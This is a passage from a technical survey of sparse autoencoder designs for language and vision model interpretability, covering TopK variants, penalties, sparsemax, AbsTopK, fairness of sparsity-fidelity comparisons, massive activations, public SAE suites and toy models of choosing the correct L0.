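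Multi-TopK addresses this by training the same SAE with k and 4k active latents at once, minimising L(k) + L(4k)/8, where L(k) is the reconstruction error with k active latents. The error then keeps falling as more latents are activated, and a fixed threshold does about as well as TopK at every sparsity level. However, the error at k itself is slightly higher.

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, address the same weakness by putting a penalty back. They test two penalties, both of which act on the values before the selection:

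- **The off-support penalty** adds up the positive pre-activations that miss the top k. For the values 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 with k = 2, it is 3.2. It pushes latents towards zero on inputs where they don't belong, without shrinking the ones in use.
- **The ratio penalty** divides the sum of the values by the square root of the sum of their squares. The square of this ratio gives an effective number of active latents, which is about 3 for the same four values. Doubling all the values leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty favours concentrated codes without making them weaker overall.

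Both penalties skip any latent that isn't in the top k for at least one input in the current batch. Such a latent gets no gradient from the main reconstruction error, so a penalty could only push it down. Without this exemption, the off-support penalty raised the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192 in one setting.

Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs on image embeddings from three vision models, with two datasets and three values of k. They scored each latent by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. The off-support penalty raised the average score in all 18 settings and changed explained variance by at most half a percentage point. The smallest gain was from 0.586 to 0.594, and the largest was from 0.346 to 0.474. The ratio penalty improved the scores less but slightly improved reconstruction in every setting. With either penalty, reconstruction error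 no longer rose when they kept more than k latents after training.

The size of the gains is somewhat uncertain because each penalty's strength was chosen to maximise the same similarity score, on separate validation images. The score also measures similarity using the vision model whose embeddings the SAE decomposes. A check against human labels supports the direction of the result. For one vision model at k = 32, the average share of a latent's activating images that belonged to its most common class rose from 24% to 38% with the off-support penalty. The penalties were not tested on language models in this work.

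### Selection under noise

TopK keeps only the k largest pre-activations, so a tiny change in them can change which latents are active. Baker and Li's SAEs are an extreme test of this because they add learned noise before the selection. Their encoder outputs a mean and a noise level for each latent.

They trained these SAEs on the residual stream of a one-layer language model, with 2,048 latents and an L0 of 256, and repeated most configurations with 13 random seeds. To measure stability, they encoded each token twice with fresh noise, then divided the number of latents active in both passes by the number active in at least one. This overlap is 1 if both passes activate the same latents and about 0.067 for two random sets of 256 latents.

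| Initial noise level | TopK: variance explained | TopK: overlap | BatchTopK: variance explained | BatchTopK: overlap | JumpReLU: variance explained | JumpReLU: overlap | JumpReLU: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 25% | 0.08 | 25% | 0.08 | 34% | 0.26 | 122 |
| 0.223 | 47% | 0.11 | 48% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.55 | 331 |
| 0.135 | 61% | 0.17 | 62% | 0.13 | 71% | 0.72 | 268 |
| 0.050 | 75% | 0.29 | 77% | 0.21 | 78% | 0.71 | 270 |

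Without noise, the three designs explained 90%, 95% and 92% of the variance.

The small gaps between ranked pre-activations explain the TopK result. In a TopK SAE trained without noise, the 256th and 257th largest pre-activations typically differed by only 0.0001, while the lowest noise level in the experiment was about 0.05. In one SAE with an initial noise level of 0.223, only 29% of the active latents would have been in the top 256 without noise. Another 24% had a mean of zero and were active only by chance. The noisy SAEs' loss also penalizes the means and noise levels, but removing this penalty recovered only 4% of the lost reconstruction quality, so the noise itself causes nearly all of the drop.

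JumpReLU latents were much more stable, probably because each one depends only on its own pre-activation, so noise in the rest of the dictionary can't deactivate it. Strong noise did make JumpReLU's L0 drift both above and below the target.

Baker and Li attribute the poor reconstructions of TopK and BatchTopK to unstable selection, because reconstruction quality and overlap fell together as the noise increased. But stronger noise would reduce both even if neither affected the other. At the lowest noise level, the JumpReLU SAE kept 85% of its noiseless performance and the TopK SAE 83%, although the JumpReLU selection was far more stable. Noise in the strengths must therefore account for much of the loss.

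Ordinary SAEs don't add this kind of noise, and an L0 of 256 out of 2,048 latents is unusually dense, so many similar values lie close to the cutoff. Swapping two latents with nearly equal strengths may also matter little for reconstruction, but it matters more to someone reading the code, because two almost identical activations can produce different lists of active latents. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* examines a more realistic version of the problem by checking whether a latent stays active when someone rewrites a text without changing its meaning.

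### Letting the input set the budget

BatchTopK varies the number of active latents per input as a side effect of ranking activations across a batch. Other designs estimate a suitable number for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) scores the complexity of the text, converts the score into k, and applies TopK. It needs one training run rather than one for each sparsity level. The paper shows that complex texts receive more latents, but this follows from the design and isn't evidence that such texts need more.

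*SoftSAE* (2026) trains a small network to predict k for each input. For most of training, it uses a soft version of TopK selection so that gradients from the reconstruction error can reach the predicted k. Without a penalty, the network would activate the entire dictionary, so *SoftSAE* adds one when the expected k exceeds a set budget. Late in training, it freezes the small network and switches to ordinary TopK.

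A single limit on active latents can also cover several layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) does this for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its activation. For L layers, it keeps the L × k highest-scoring latents for each token, regardless of layer. Each latent's score is its positive pre-activation multiplied by the length of its decoder weights, so a latent isn't selected merely because its layer has larger latent activations.

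Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, do without a budget. They use sparsemax, a function that turns a list of scores into non-negative weights that add up to 1:

sparsemax(z)ᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0)

The threshold τ is whatever number makes the weights add up to 1. To find it, the algorithm goes down the ranked scores and finds the largest group whose members would all stay above τ. Applied to the two inputs from the BatchTopK example, sparsemax gives:

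| Input | Scores | τ | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.73, 0.23, 0.03, 0 |

Sparsemax keeps one latent for A and three for B, the reverse of BatchTopK. The number it keeps depends on the differences between scores, so an input with many similar scores gets many latents. Wang and colleagues regard this as a measure of complexity. But scaling up all the scores widens the differences, so a longer activation can get fewer latents even if it contains the same features. Sparsemax also subtracts τ from every score it keeps, as soft thresholding does. Because the weights must add up to 1, adding a feature to the input tends to lower the weights of the others, which makes a weight harder to interpret as the strength of a feature.

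On the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues report the following normalised errors:

| Dictionary size | TopK | BatchTopK | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 6,144 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.038 |
| 12,288 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.004 |
| 24,576 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.039 |

These numbers are weak evidence for sparsemax. The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had k = 32, but Wang and colleagues give no L0 for sparsemax on text, so it may simply have used more latents. The errors also rise and fall as the dictionary grows, although a larger dictionary should usually lower them, so something other than the activation function seems to have a large effect.

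Their image experiments are more informative. The full design replaces the usual encoder and decoder with an attention layer, which uses one set of learned vectors both to score the concepts and to reconstruct the activation. To separate the effect of this layer from that of sparsemax, they classified ImageNet images from reconstructions that used only ten latents per class. An ordinary ReLU SAE reached 22% accuracy, the attention layer with a ReLU 24%, an ordinary SAE with sparsemax 40%, and the full design 42%. Most of the gain comes from sparsemax. A TopK SAE with k = 32 reached 33% on the same test.

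Sparsemax used 24 latents per image on average, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this number can guide the choice of k in other SAEs. They retrained BatchTopK and TopK with k = 24 instead of 32 and tested them on food photographs. BatchTopK improved on all five measures, while TopK improved on three and got worse on two. Testing two values of k on one dataset isn't enough to show that 24 is the best choice.

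### One latent for two opposites

All these rules discard negative pre-activations, however large. A latent can only add a positive multiple of its direction, so an SAE needs two latents to cover a direction and its opposite. In the first worked example, latents 4 and 5 are such a pair, pointing along (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). *AbsTopK* removes this restriction by keeping the k values furthest from zero, with their signs. For the pre-activations 2, −3, 1 and −0.5 with k = 2, TopK keeps 2 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 2 and −3.

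The argument for allowing latents to be negative is that many concepts come in opposing pairs. Using pairs of sentences that differ in only one word, *AbsTopK* finds a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". A TopK SAE would have to represent this contrast with two latents that have no visible connection.

*AbsTopK* compares the design with TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. It reports lower reconstruction errors at most sparsity levels and better results on a set of seven probing and steering tasks. A further experiment steers two of the models towards safer answers by changing their activations. It measures safety with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and checks for side effects with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The comparison includes difference-in-means, which finds a direction by subtracting the average activation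 on one set of labelled examples from the average on another. In this table, higher scores are better on both tests:

| Model and layer | TopK: HarmBench / MMLU | AbsTopK: HarmBench / MMLU | Difference-in-means: HarmBench / MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 78.2 / 75.2 | 81.3 / 75.9 | 80.6 / 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 77.0 / 75.0 | 79.0 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 69.8 / 49.1 | 70.2 / 51.3 | 70.8 / 51.0 |
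| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 71.7 / 51.0 | 72.0 / 50.8 |

AbsTopK beats TopK on both tests in every row, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. It is roughly level with difference-in-means, and its HarmBench score is lower in three of four rows. The comparison with JumpReLU is weak evidence about JumpReLU SAEs as researchers normally train them, because *AbsTopK* varied their sparsity by setting the threshold by hand.

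The comparison with TopK at equal dictionary size also favours AbsTopK. An AbsTopK SAE with M latents computes the same reconstructions as a TopK SAE with 2M latents in which every latent has a mirror image. AbsTopK therefore has twice as many directions to choose from as a TopK SAE with M latents, with no more parameters. A TopK SAE with 2M latents could learn the same solution, or a better one whose latents don't come in mirrored pairs.

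A more basic objection is that opposite directions don't always represent opposite concepts. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, superposition placed unrelated features in opposite directions because they rarely occurred together. AbsTopK could assign such a pair to a single latent, positive for one feature and negative for the other. That latent would be polysemantic, like the neurons that SAEs are meant to replace.

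## Which design reconstructs best at a given sparsity?

Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs all reconstruct activations better than L1 SAEs with the same L0. These four differ much less from one another, and their ranking depends on the language model and the fidelity measure.

### What makes a comparison fair?

Each point on a sparsity-fidelity curve comes from a separate SAE, trained with its own value of λ (or k, for TopK designs) and then measured on text. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took these measurements on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens such as the start-of-text marker.

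A gap between two curves reflects the designs themselves only if other things are equal. Dictionary size is the most obvious of these. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the normalised error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4, where M is the number of latents:

L(M, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln M − 0.042 ln k ln M) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For 131,072 latents and k = 64, this gives an error of about 0.37. Doubling the number of latents lowers the error by 6%, and doubling k lowers it by 10%. Both effects are larger in small dictionaries. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) started from a GPT-2 SAE with 3,072 latents and k = 64, and found that doubling the number of latents reduced the error by 12% and doubling k reduced it by 24%.

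The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports on BatchTopK SAEs with about 64,000 latents trained on Qwen3-8B. One trained on 5 million tokens recovered 98.4% of the language model's loss, and one trained on 500 million recovered 98.9%, at nearly the same L0. The unrecovered share fell by about a third, from 1.6% to 1.1%.

Researchers also need to compare the L0 each SAE reaches, which can differ from the target L0. In the same experiments, choosing the 5 million training tokens by a selection rule instead of at random lowered the L0 from 86 to 63. That SAE recovered only 96.8% of the loss, but it also used a quarter fewer latents, so the two results are weak evidence about which tokens are better to train on. Bussmann and colleagues criticise *Jumping Ahead* for sometimes comparing the SAEs closest to a desired L0 even when their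 actual values differ considerably. This is less of a problem when comparing whole curves, since one can read both curves at the same L0. Gao and colleagues interpolated between trained SAEs for this reason.

Equal tuning is the hardest condition to meet. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained all their designs with the same learning rate, but they turned off the optimiser's momentum after finding that this slightly helped JumpReLU SAEs, and they also tuned the JumpReLU bandwidth. A TopK SAE might have done better with settings tuned for it.

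### The comparisons of 2024

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, ProLU and gated SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. With 32,768 latents, TopK had lower squared error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, and about the same error as gated SAEs. Its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. With 131,072 latents, TopK also raised the language model's loss less than all three alternatives did. At an L0 of 128, this was true even when TopK was compared with SAEs that had the same squared error.

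In June 2024, Cunningham and Conerly of Anthropic compared TopK and gated SAEs with standard L1 SAEs. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues' summary of the results, the latents of TopK and gated SAEs were about equally interpretable. But TopK SAEs had more latents that were active very often, and these were harder to interpret when L0 was high.

A month later, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the largest comparison of that year. They trained JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs with 131,072 latents on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE was trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point the training curves had levelled off for every design. At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs raised the language model's loss less than gated SAEs did, and they matched TopK SAEs or, often, did slightly better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called this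 "a mild improvement". Preliminary experiments on Pythia models gave very similar results.

Bussmann and colleagues then compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on two smaller models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, at L0 values near 16, 32 and 64. They trained the autoencoders on 1 billion tokens, an eighth as many as the Gemma 2 9B study used.

| Comparison | Squared error | Rise in the language model's loss |
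|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and TopK, both models | BatchTopK better at nearly all settings | BatchTopK better at nearly all settings |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU, GPT-2 Small | BatchTopK better | BatchTopK better |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU, Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK better | BatchTopK better at L0 = 16, JumpReLU better at 32 and 64 |

The JumpReLU SAEs may have been at a disadvantage here. Bussmann and colleagues used a bandwidth of 0.001, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues had chosen for activations rescaled to a mean squared length of 1. Bussmann and colleagues don't mention rescaling theirs. Without rescaling, that bandwidth would be far too narrow, and few inputs would contribute to any threshold's gradient.

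### Why the measure changes the ranking

Bussmann and colleagues also found that JumpReLU raised the language model's loss less than both TopK designs on Gemma 2 2B, except at the lowest L0. The rise in loss is the main measure in *Jumping Ahead*, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to about whether JumpReLU is the best design. It is still unclear why BatchTopK had lower squared error on Gemma 2 2B but raised the model's loss more.

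Bussmann and colleagues don't offer a reason. One possibility is that squared error gives long activations more weight than is proportional to their effect on later layers. Gemma 2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size at the start of every attention and MLP block, so the effect of an error on a block's input depends on its size relative to the length of the activation.

Suppose one token's activation has a squared length of 100 and another's has a squared length of 1. One SAE leaves squared errors of 2 and 0.5 on these tokens, and a second leaves 4 and 0.1. The first SAE has the lower total error, 2.5 against 4.1. But its relative errors are 2% and 50%, compared with 4% and 10% for the second. The second SAE therefore probably harms the model's predictions less.

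BatchTopK would tend to behave like the first SAE because it favours long activations, but this can't be the full explanation. JumpReLU training also minimises squared error, and BatchTopK was better on both measures on GPT-2 Small, which rescales its activations in a similar way. Gao and colleagues avoided the issue by scaling every activation to length 1 before training.

A related problem makes squared error look far better than it should. Many language models have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries at a few token positions. As a result, most of the variance can lie along a single direction, called the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan split the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) accordingly:

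FVU = w · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) · FVU_rest

Here w is the share of the variance that lies along PC1. TopK SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the published error is only about (1 − w) times the error outside PC1. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.9%. An SAE there explains 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside PC1.

| Language model | Share of variance along PC1 | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
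|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

This doesn't change the ranking of two designs that both reconstruct PC1 well, because it divides both errors by the same factor. But it makes the gap between them look tiny, and it means one can't compare FVU across language models.

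SAEs also waste capacity on PC1. On tokens with massive activations, the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with it. Delisle and Tan therefore removed PC1 from the activations before training and added it back to the reconstructions afterwards. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the other models, and the damage to Qwen's predictions fell by 44%. For Qwen, handling PC1 separately seems to matter more than the choice among the newer activation functions.

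### Newer results on language models

Delisle and Tan also trained all five main designs on eight language models, aiming for an L0 of 64. They wanted to know whether SAEs trained from different random starts learn the same latents, so they did not rank the designs by reconstruction. Still, their results for GPT-2 allow a rough comparison:

| Design | L0 | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64.0 | 0.141 |
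| JumpReLU, thresholds reset from the data at intervals | 65.2 | 0.140 |
| JumpReLU, learned thresholds | 57.0 | 0.163 |
| Gated | 56.8 | 0.157 |
| Gated, with an added L1 penalty on the strengths | 59.9 | 0.146 |

The TopK SAEs with other values of k suggest that raising L0 from 57 to 64 should lower the error by about 4%. After that correction, SAEs with learned thresholds are still about 11% worse than TopK SAEs, and ordinary gated SAEs are about 7% worse. The other two designs are within about 1% of TopK. Differences of about 1% mean little, since a second set of TopK SAEs with slightly different training and test text had an error of 0.149.

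Learned thresholds probably did poorly because training was short. Each SAE trained on 82 million activations, drawn repeatedly from a pool of 5 million, compared with 8 billion in the study that favoured JumpReLU. The researcher who tried both JumpReLU recipes found that the original one needed about 2 billion tokens. For short runs, these results favour designs that don't learn their thresholds by gradient descent.

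The gated result is more surprising, because an L1 penalty on the strengths should cause shrinkage and increase the error. Delisle and Tan's explanation is that several latents that each point partly along PC1 can reconstruct it if their other components cancel, but an L1 penalty discourages this because it requires larger strengths than a single well-aligned latent does. Adding a weak L1 penalty to a TopK SAE likewise left reconstruction almost unchanged, but made the most important latents much more consistent across training runs. Two SAEs can therefore have the same sparsity and fidelity but quite different dictionaries.

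### Latents that are active all the time

A latent that represents one specific concept should usually be inactive, but TopK and JumpReLU SAEs tend to have some latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more of these latents in both designs than in gated SAEs, with JumpReLU SAEs having about as many as TopK SAEs or fewer. When they lowered the threshold to 1% of tokens, gated SAEs had about as many such latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was high.

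In each of these SAEs, fewer than 80 of the 131,072 latents (under 0.06%) were active on more than 10% of tokens. These latents can still make up a noticeable part of the code. Each one adds more than 0.1 to the mean L0, so 79 of them would add more than 7.9, and every SAE in the comparison had an L0 below 100.

The argument for calling frequent latents defects is that they are harder to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found this for JumpReLU SAEs, although the frequent latents became more interpretable as L0 fell. McDougall and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict which texts would activate the latent, and frequent latents scored slightly worse. However, a signal present in most text may be hard to describe from examples even if the model being studied uses it.

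Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argued the other side in their 2025 paper *Dense SAE latents are features, not bugs*. Delisle and Tan report that Sun and Stolfo's team found pairs of frequent latents in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs whose decoder directions point opposite ways along PC1. One would expect such pairs for a real quantity that is always present and can be positive or negative, because one latent would cover each sign and together they would be active on almost every token.

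Delisle and Tan's results suggest that the signal can be real even when the individual latents are arbitrary. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 27 of the 64 latents active on an ordinary token were partly aligned with PC1. The dictionary contained at most about a hundred such latents, so a typical one must have been active on roughly a quarter of tokens or more. PC1 is well defined, but when Delisle and Tan trained a second SAE from a different random start, almost none of the partly aligned latents reappeared. However, some dictionaries had a latent that pointed almost exactly along PC1, and it recurred in every run.

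McDougall and colleagues used a strong version of their penalty on frequent latents to eliminate all latents active on more than 10% of tokens from their JumpReLU SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had warned that this might worsen reconstruction. They thought gated SAEs might already reconstruct almost as well as possible without very frequent latents, in which case removing these latents from a JumpReLU SAE would move its reconstruction-sparsity curve back towards the gated one. If a frequent latent carries a real signal, the penalty forces the SAE to drop that signal or divide it among rarer latents. Removing PC1 before training avoids this for one direction, because the signal along PC1 is added back to the reconstruction unchanged.

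### Dead latents, computing cost and tuning

Dead latents used to waste a large part of big dictionaries. Gao and colleagues mention an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. The problem is now much smaller in most designs. In the Gemma 2 9B comparison, both the JumpReLU SAEs and the TopK SAEs trained with AuxK had few dead latents. AuxK also slightly improved reconstruction at the same L0.

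Gated SAEs trained with their original loss did much worse. At layer 20, about 40% of their latents were dead even though Rajamanoharan and colleagues reset them periodically. Weighting the gate's L1 penalty by the lengths of the decoder columns removed the need for resets and gave a similar sparsity-fidelity curve.

The designs also differ in how much computation they need. Comparing pre-activations with thresholds takes little, but TopK has to search through perhaps 100,000 or more values for each input. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a much faster approximate search and found that it hardly affected reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues got good results from approximate searches that find at least 75% to 97.5% of the true top values. When they divided a dictionary among several processors, each processor selected its own share of the active latents. This is fast, but latents on different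 processors are never compared with each other.

Selecting a fixed number of latents can also save computation, because it sets in advance how many decoder columns are needed. If an SAE has 131,072 latents and 70 are active, a decoder that skips the inactive ones does about 1,900 times less arithmetic. But the encoder is as large as the full decoder and still has to compute every pre-activation, so the forward pass becomes at most about twice as fast.

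The saving is greater for models that reconstruct several layers at once, where each latent has a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. McDougall and colleagues typically train these models with BatchTopK, then convert them to JumpReLU. They set a separate threshold for each latent so that about the same latents are active as in training, whereas Bussmann and colleagues use one threshold for the whole dictionary.

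Tuning the sparsity penalty can take more compute than any single training run. To reach L0 values of 16, 32 and 64 with JumpReLU, Bussmann and colleagues needed λ values of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. Delisle and Tan's L1 SAEs required penalty coefficients from 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B to 11.9 for Gemma 2 9B, and even after this tuning, L0 ranged from 49 to 74 against a target of 64. Gated SAEs were also sensitive to the coefficient. On Pythia-6.9B, raising it from 7 to 8 lowered L0 from about 70 to 58, and one training run on Qwen-2.5-7B failed completely.

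TopK avoids this search, and so do JumpReLU SAEs trained towards a target L0, although these still need a suitable bandwidth and initial thresholds.

### What the large public suites use

Most researchers download SAEs for large models from a few public suites rather than train their own, so the choices of a few teams affect much of the field.

| Suite | Activation function | Language models | Where in the model | Latents per SAE |
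|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (August 2024) | JumpReLU | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | Residual stream, MLP, attention | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope (October 2024) | TopK | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, MLP, attention | 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | JumpReLU | Gemma 3: 270M to 27B | Residual stream, MLP, attention | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | TopK | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 |
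| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (June 2026) | JumpReLU | Qwen3: 1.7B, 4B, 8B | Residual stream, MLP, attention | 16,000 and 65,000 |

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, chose JumpReLU because it had done slightly better than the alternatives and because it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. Their main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately. It covers every layer of the 2B and 9B models but only three layers of the 27B model.

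Gemma Scope trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, with more tokens for wider dictionaries. It followed the original JumpReLU recipe, with batches of 4,096 tokens and a λ that rose from zero over the first 10,000 steps. It left out special tokens and rescaled the activations at each site, which allowed the same settings everywhere. The project used more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. It also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk, because recomputing them for each training run would have cost at least ten times as much.

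*Gemma Scope 2* extends the suite to every layer of five Gemma 3 models. For most layers, it offers dictionaries of 16,000 and 256,000 latents with target L0 values of 10 and 100, and it offers a wider choice for four layers of each model. McDougall and colleagues kept the learning rate and batch size of the first suite but used their squared L0 penalty, and raised its coefficient over 50,000 steps instead of 10,000. For the chat models, they took the corresponding base model's SAEs and trained them further on the chat model's own responses.

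McDougall and colleagues cite the earlier comparisons to justify using JumpReLU, and they write that they are less interested in new SAE designs than in using SAEs for practical tasks. For most purposes, they recommend a residual-stream SAE with 64,000 or 256,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60.

Two suites for Qwen models appeared in 2026 and made opposite choices. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team itself, uses TopK with k = 50 or 100 and AuxK with the usual weight. It reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs. Activations with extremely large norms, which occurred most often at the first token of a text, made training unstable, so it drops them from the training data. Six of its seven models are base models.

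The other suite covers only chat models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes JumpReLU SAEs with target L0 values of 80 and 160, trained on 5 to 9 billion tokens of public educational text. Training used batches of 20,480 tokens and a learning rate about three times that of Gemma Scope. For Qwen3-8B, the suite so far includes only the residual stream in the first nine layers. Like *Gemma Scope 2*, the paper bases its choice of JumpReLU on earlier comparisons. *Llama Scope* (2024) cites the results of Gao and colleagues in favour of TopK.

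The suites differ on which parts of a language model are hardest to reconstruct without harming its predictions. In Gemma 2, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the loss more than replacing MLP or attention outputs. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because later layers receive everything through the residual stream, whereas the output of one sublayer is a small part of it. In the Qwen3 chat models, attention outputs were the hardest to reconstruct this way. The Gemma SAEs take the attention heads' outputs before the final linear map and the Qwen3 SAEs take them after it, which might explain some of the difference.

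Published error figures are also hard to compare between suites. Delisle and Tan measured the ratio of the error outside PC1 to the total error. The typical ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 99 for Qwen-Scope. When they excluded the extremely long activations, as the Qwen team had done in training, Qwen-Scope's ratio fell to about 1.03.

### The designs side by side

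| Design | Which latents are active | What sets the sparsity | How the selection learns | Extra loss terms | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Pre-activation above 0 | λ, by trial | Ordinary gradient | L1 penalty | Shrinkage and weak false positives |
| Gated | Gate pre-activation above 0 | λ, by trial | Ordinary gradient of the gate's own losses | L1 penalty on the gate, auxiliary reconstruction error | Decoder runs twice; many dead latents in some runs |
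| ProLU | Pre-activation above a learned threshold | λ, by trial | Artificial gradient without a window | L1 penalty | Worse reconstruction than gated or TopK |
| JumpReLU, original | Pre-activation above a learned threshold | λ, or a target L0 | STE with a narrow window | L0 penalty, sometimes a frequency penalty | Slow threshold training; some very frequent latents |
| JumpReLU, Anthropic's recipe | Pre-activation above a learned threshold | λ, by trial | STE with a wider window, plus the slope of the tanh penalty | Tanh penalty, pre-act loss | Gradient doesn't match the expected loss |
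| TopK | k largest for each input | k | Ordinary gradient through the selected latents | AuxK | Same budget for every input; some very frequent latents |
| BatchTopK | Largest in the batch, k per input on average; a fixed threshold after training | Average k | Ordinary gradient through the selected latents | AuxK | Favours long activations; L0 can drift on new text |

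## How many latents should be active?

Comparing SAEs at equal sparsity doesn't show which L0 to use, and most SAE papers treat L0 as a free choice. The blog post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* describes the usual view as assuming that the SAE with the lower error at a given L0 is better, and that any reasonably small L0 is as valid as any other. On this view, lowering L0 makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate and gives a person fewer active latents to read, but the dictionary's directions stay roughly the same.

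In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that both assumptions are false. They claim that the data have a correct L0 and that an SAE trained at a different L0 learns the wrong directions.

### Two toy models

Their smaller toy model has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with one another.

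A BatchTopK SAE trained with an L0 of 2 recovers all five directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a second SAE with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK's budget is an average. They started it at the correct solution to rule out poor initialization as the cause of a bad result, but training moved it away from that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive component of feature 0, but no components of each other.

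With negative correlations, the same four latents contained a negative component of feature 0, and with no correlation there was no mixing. The mixing grew as the correlation got stronger and as L0 fell further below 2. When L0 was below 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso worry most about the negative case, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature.

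The larger toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The most common feature is present in 34.5% of inputs and the rarest in 5%.

| L0 in training | Resulting dictionary |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and those for common features are worst |
| 11 | All 50 features recovered |
| 18 | Many latents correct, the rest mix features |

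At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary has a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built by hand from the 50 true directions.

### Why mixing lowers the error

A calculation in the paper shows how an incorrect dictionary can give a lower reconstruction error than the correct one. It assumes that feature 1 occurs alone in 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 in another 40%, while the remaining 20% contain neither. Each feature has strength 1 whenever it occurs, and only one latent may be active at a time.

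| Direction of latent 1 | Error, feature 1 alone | Error, both present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only: (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Mixed: (0.83, 0.55) | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent is slightly wrong about feature 1 alone, but it no longer misses feature 2 completely when both are present.

In the calculation, latent 2 always points at feature 2, where it is useless because feature 2 never occurs alone. An SAE could reduce its error further, to zero, by pointing latent 1 at feature 1 and latent 2 at the sum of both features, but it would then have no latent for feature 2.

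Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about this effect. Both assume that the features are perpendicular, that the SAE has one latent per feature, that its encoder weights equal its decoder directions, and that it has no biases. The first covers two features and one active latent, as in the example. The second covers any number of features and shows that the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent will move away from it.

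The proof of the second theorem tilts the direction of latent i slightly, by an amount ε, towards feature j:

- On inputs where latent i is active and feature j is present but left out, the error falls by about 2ε·mᵢ·mⱼ, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the features' strengths.
- On inputs where feature j is absent or has its own latent active, the error rises only in proportion to ε².

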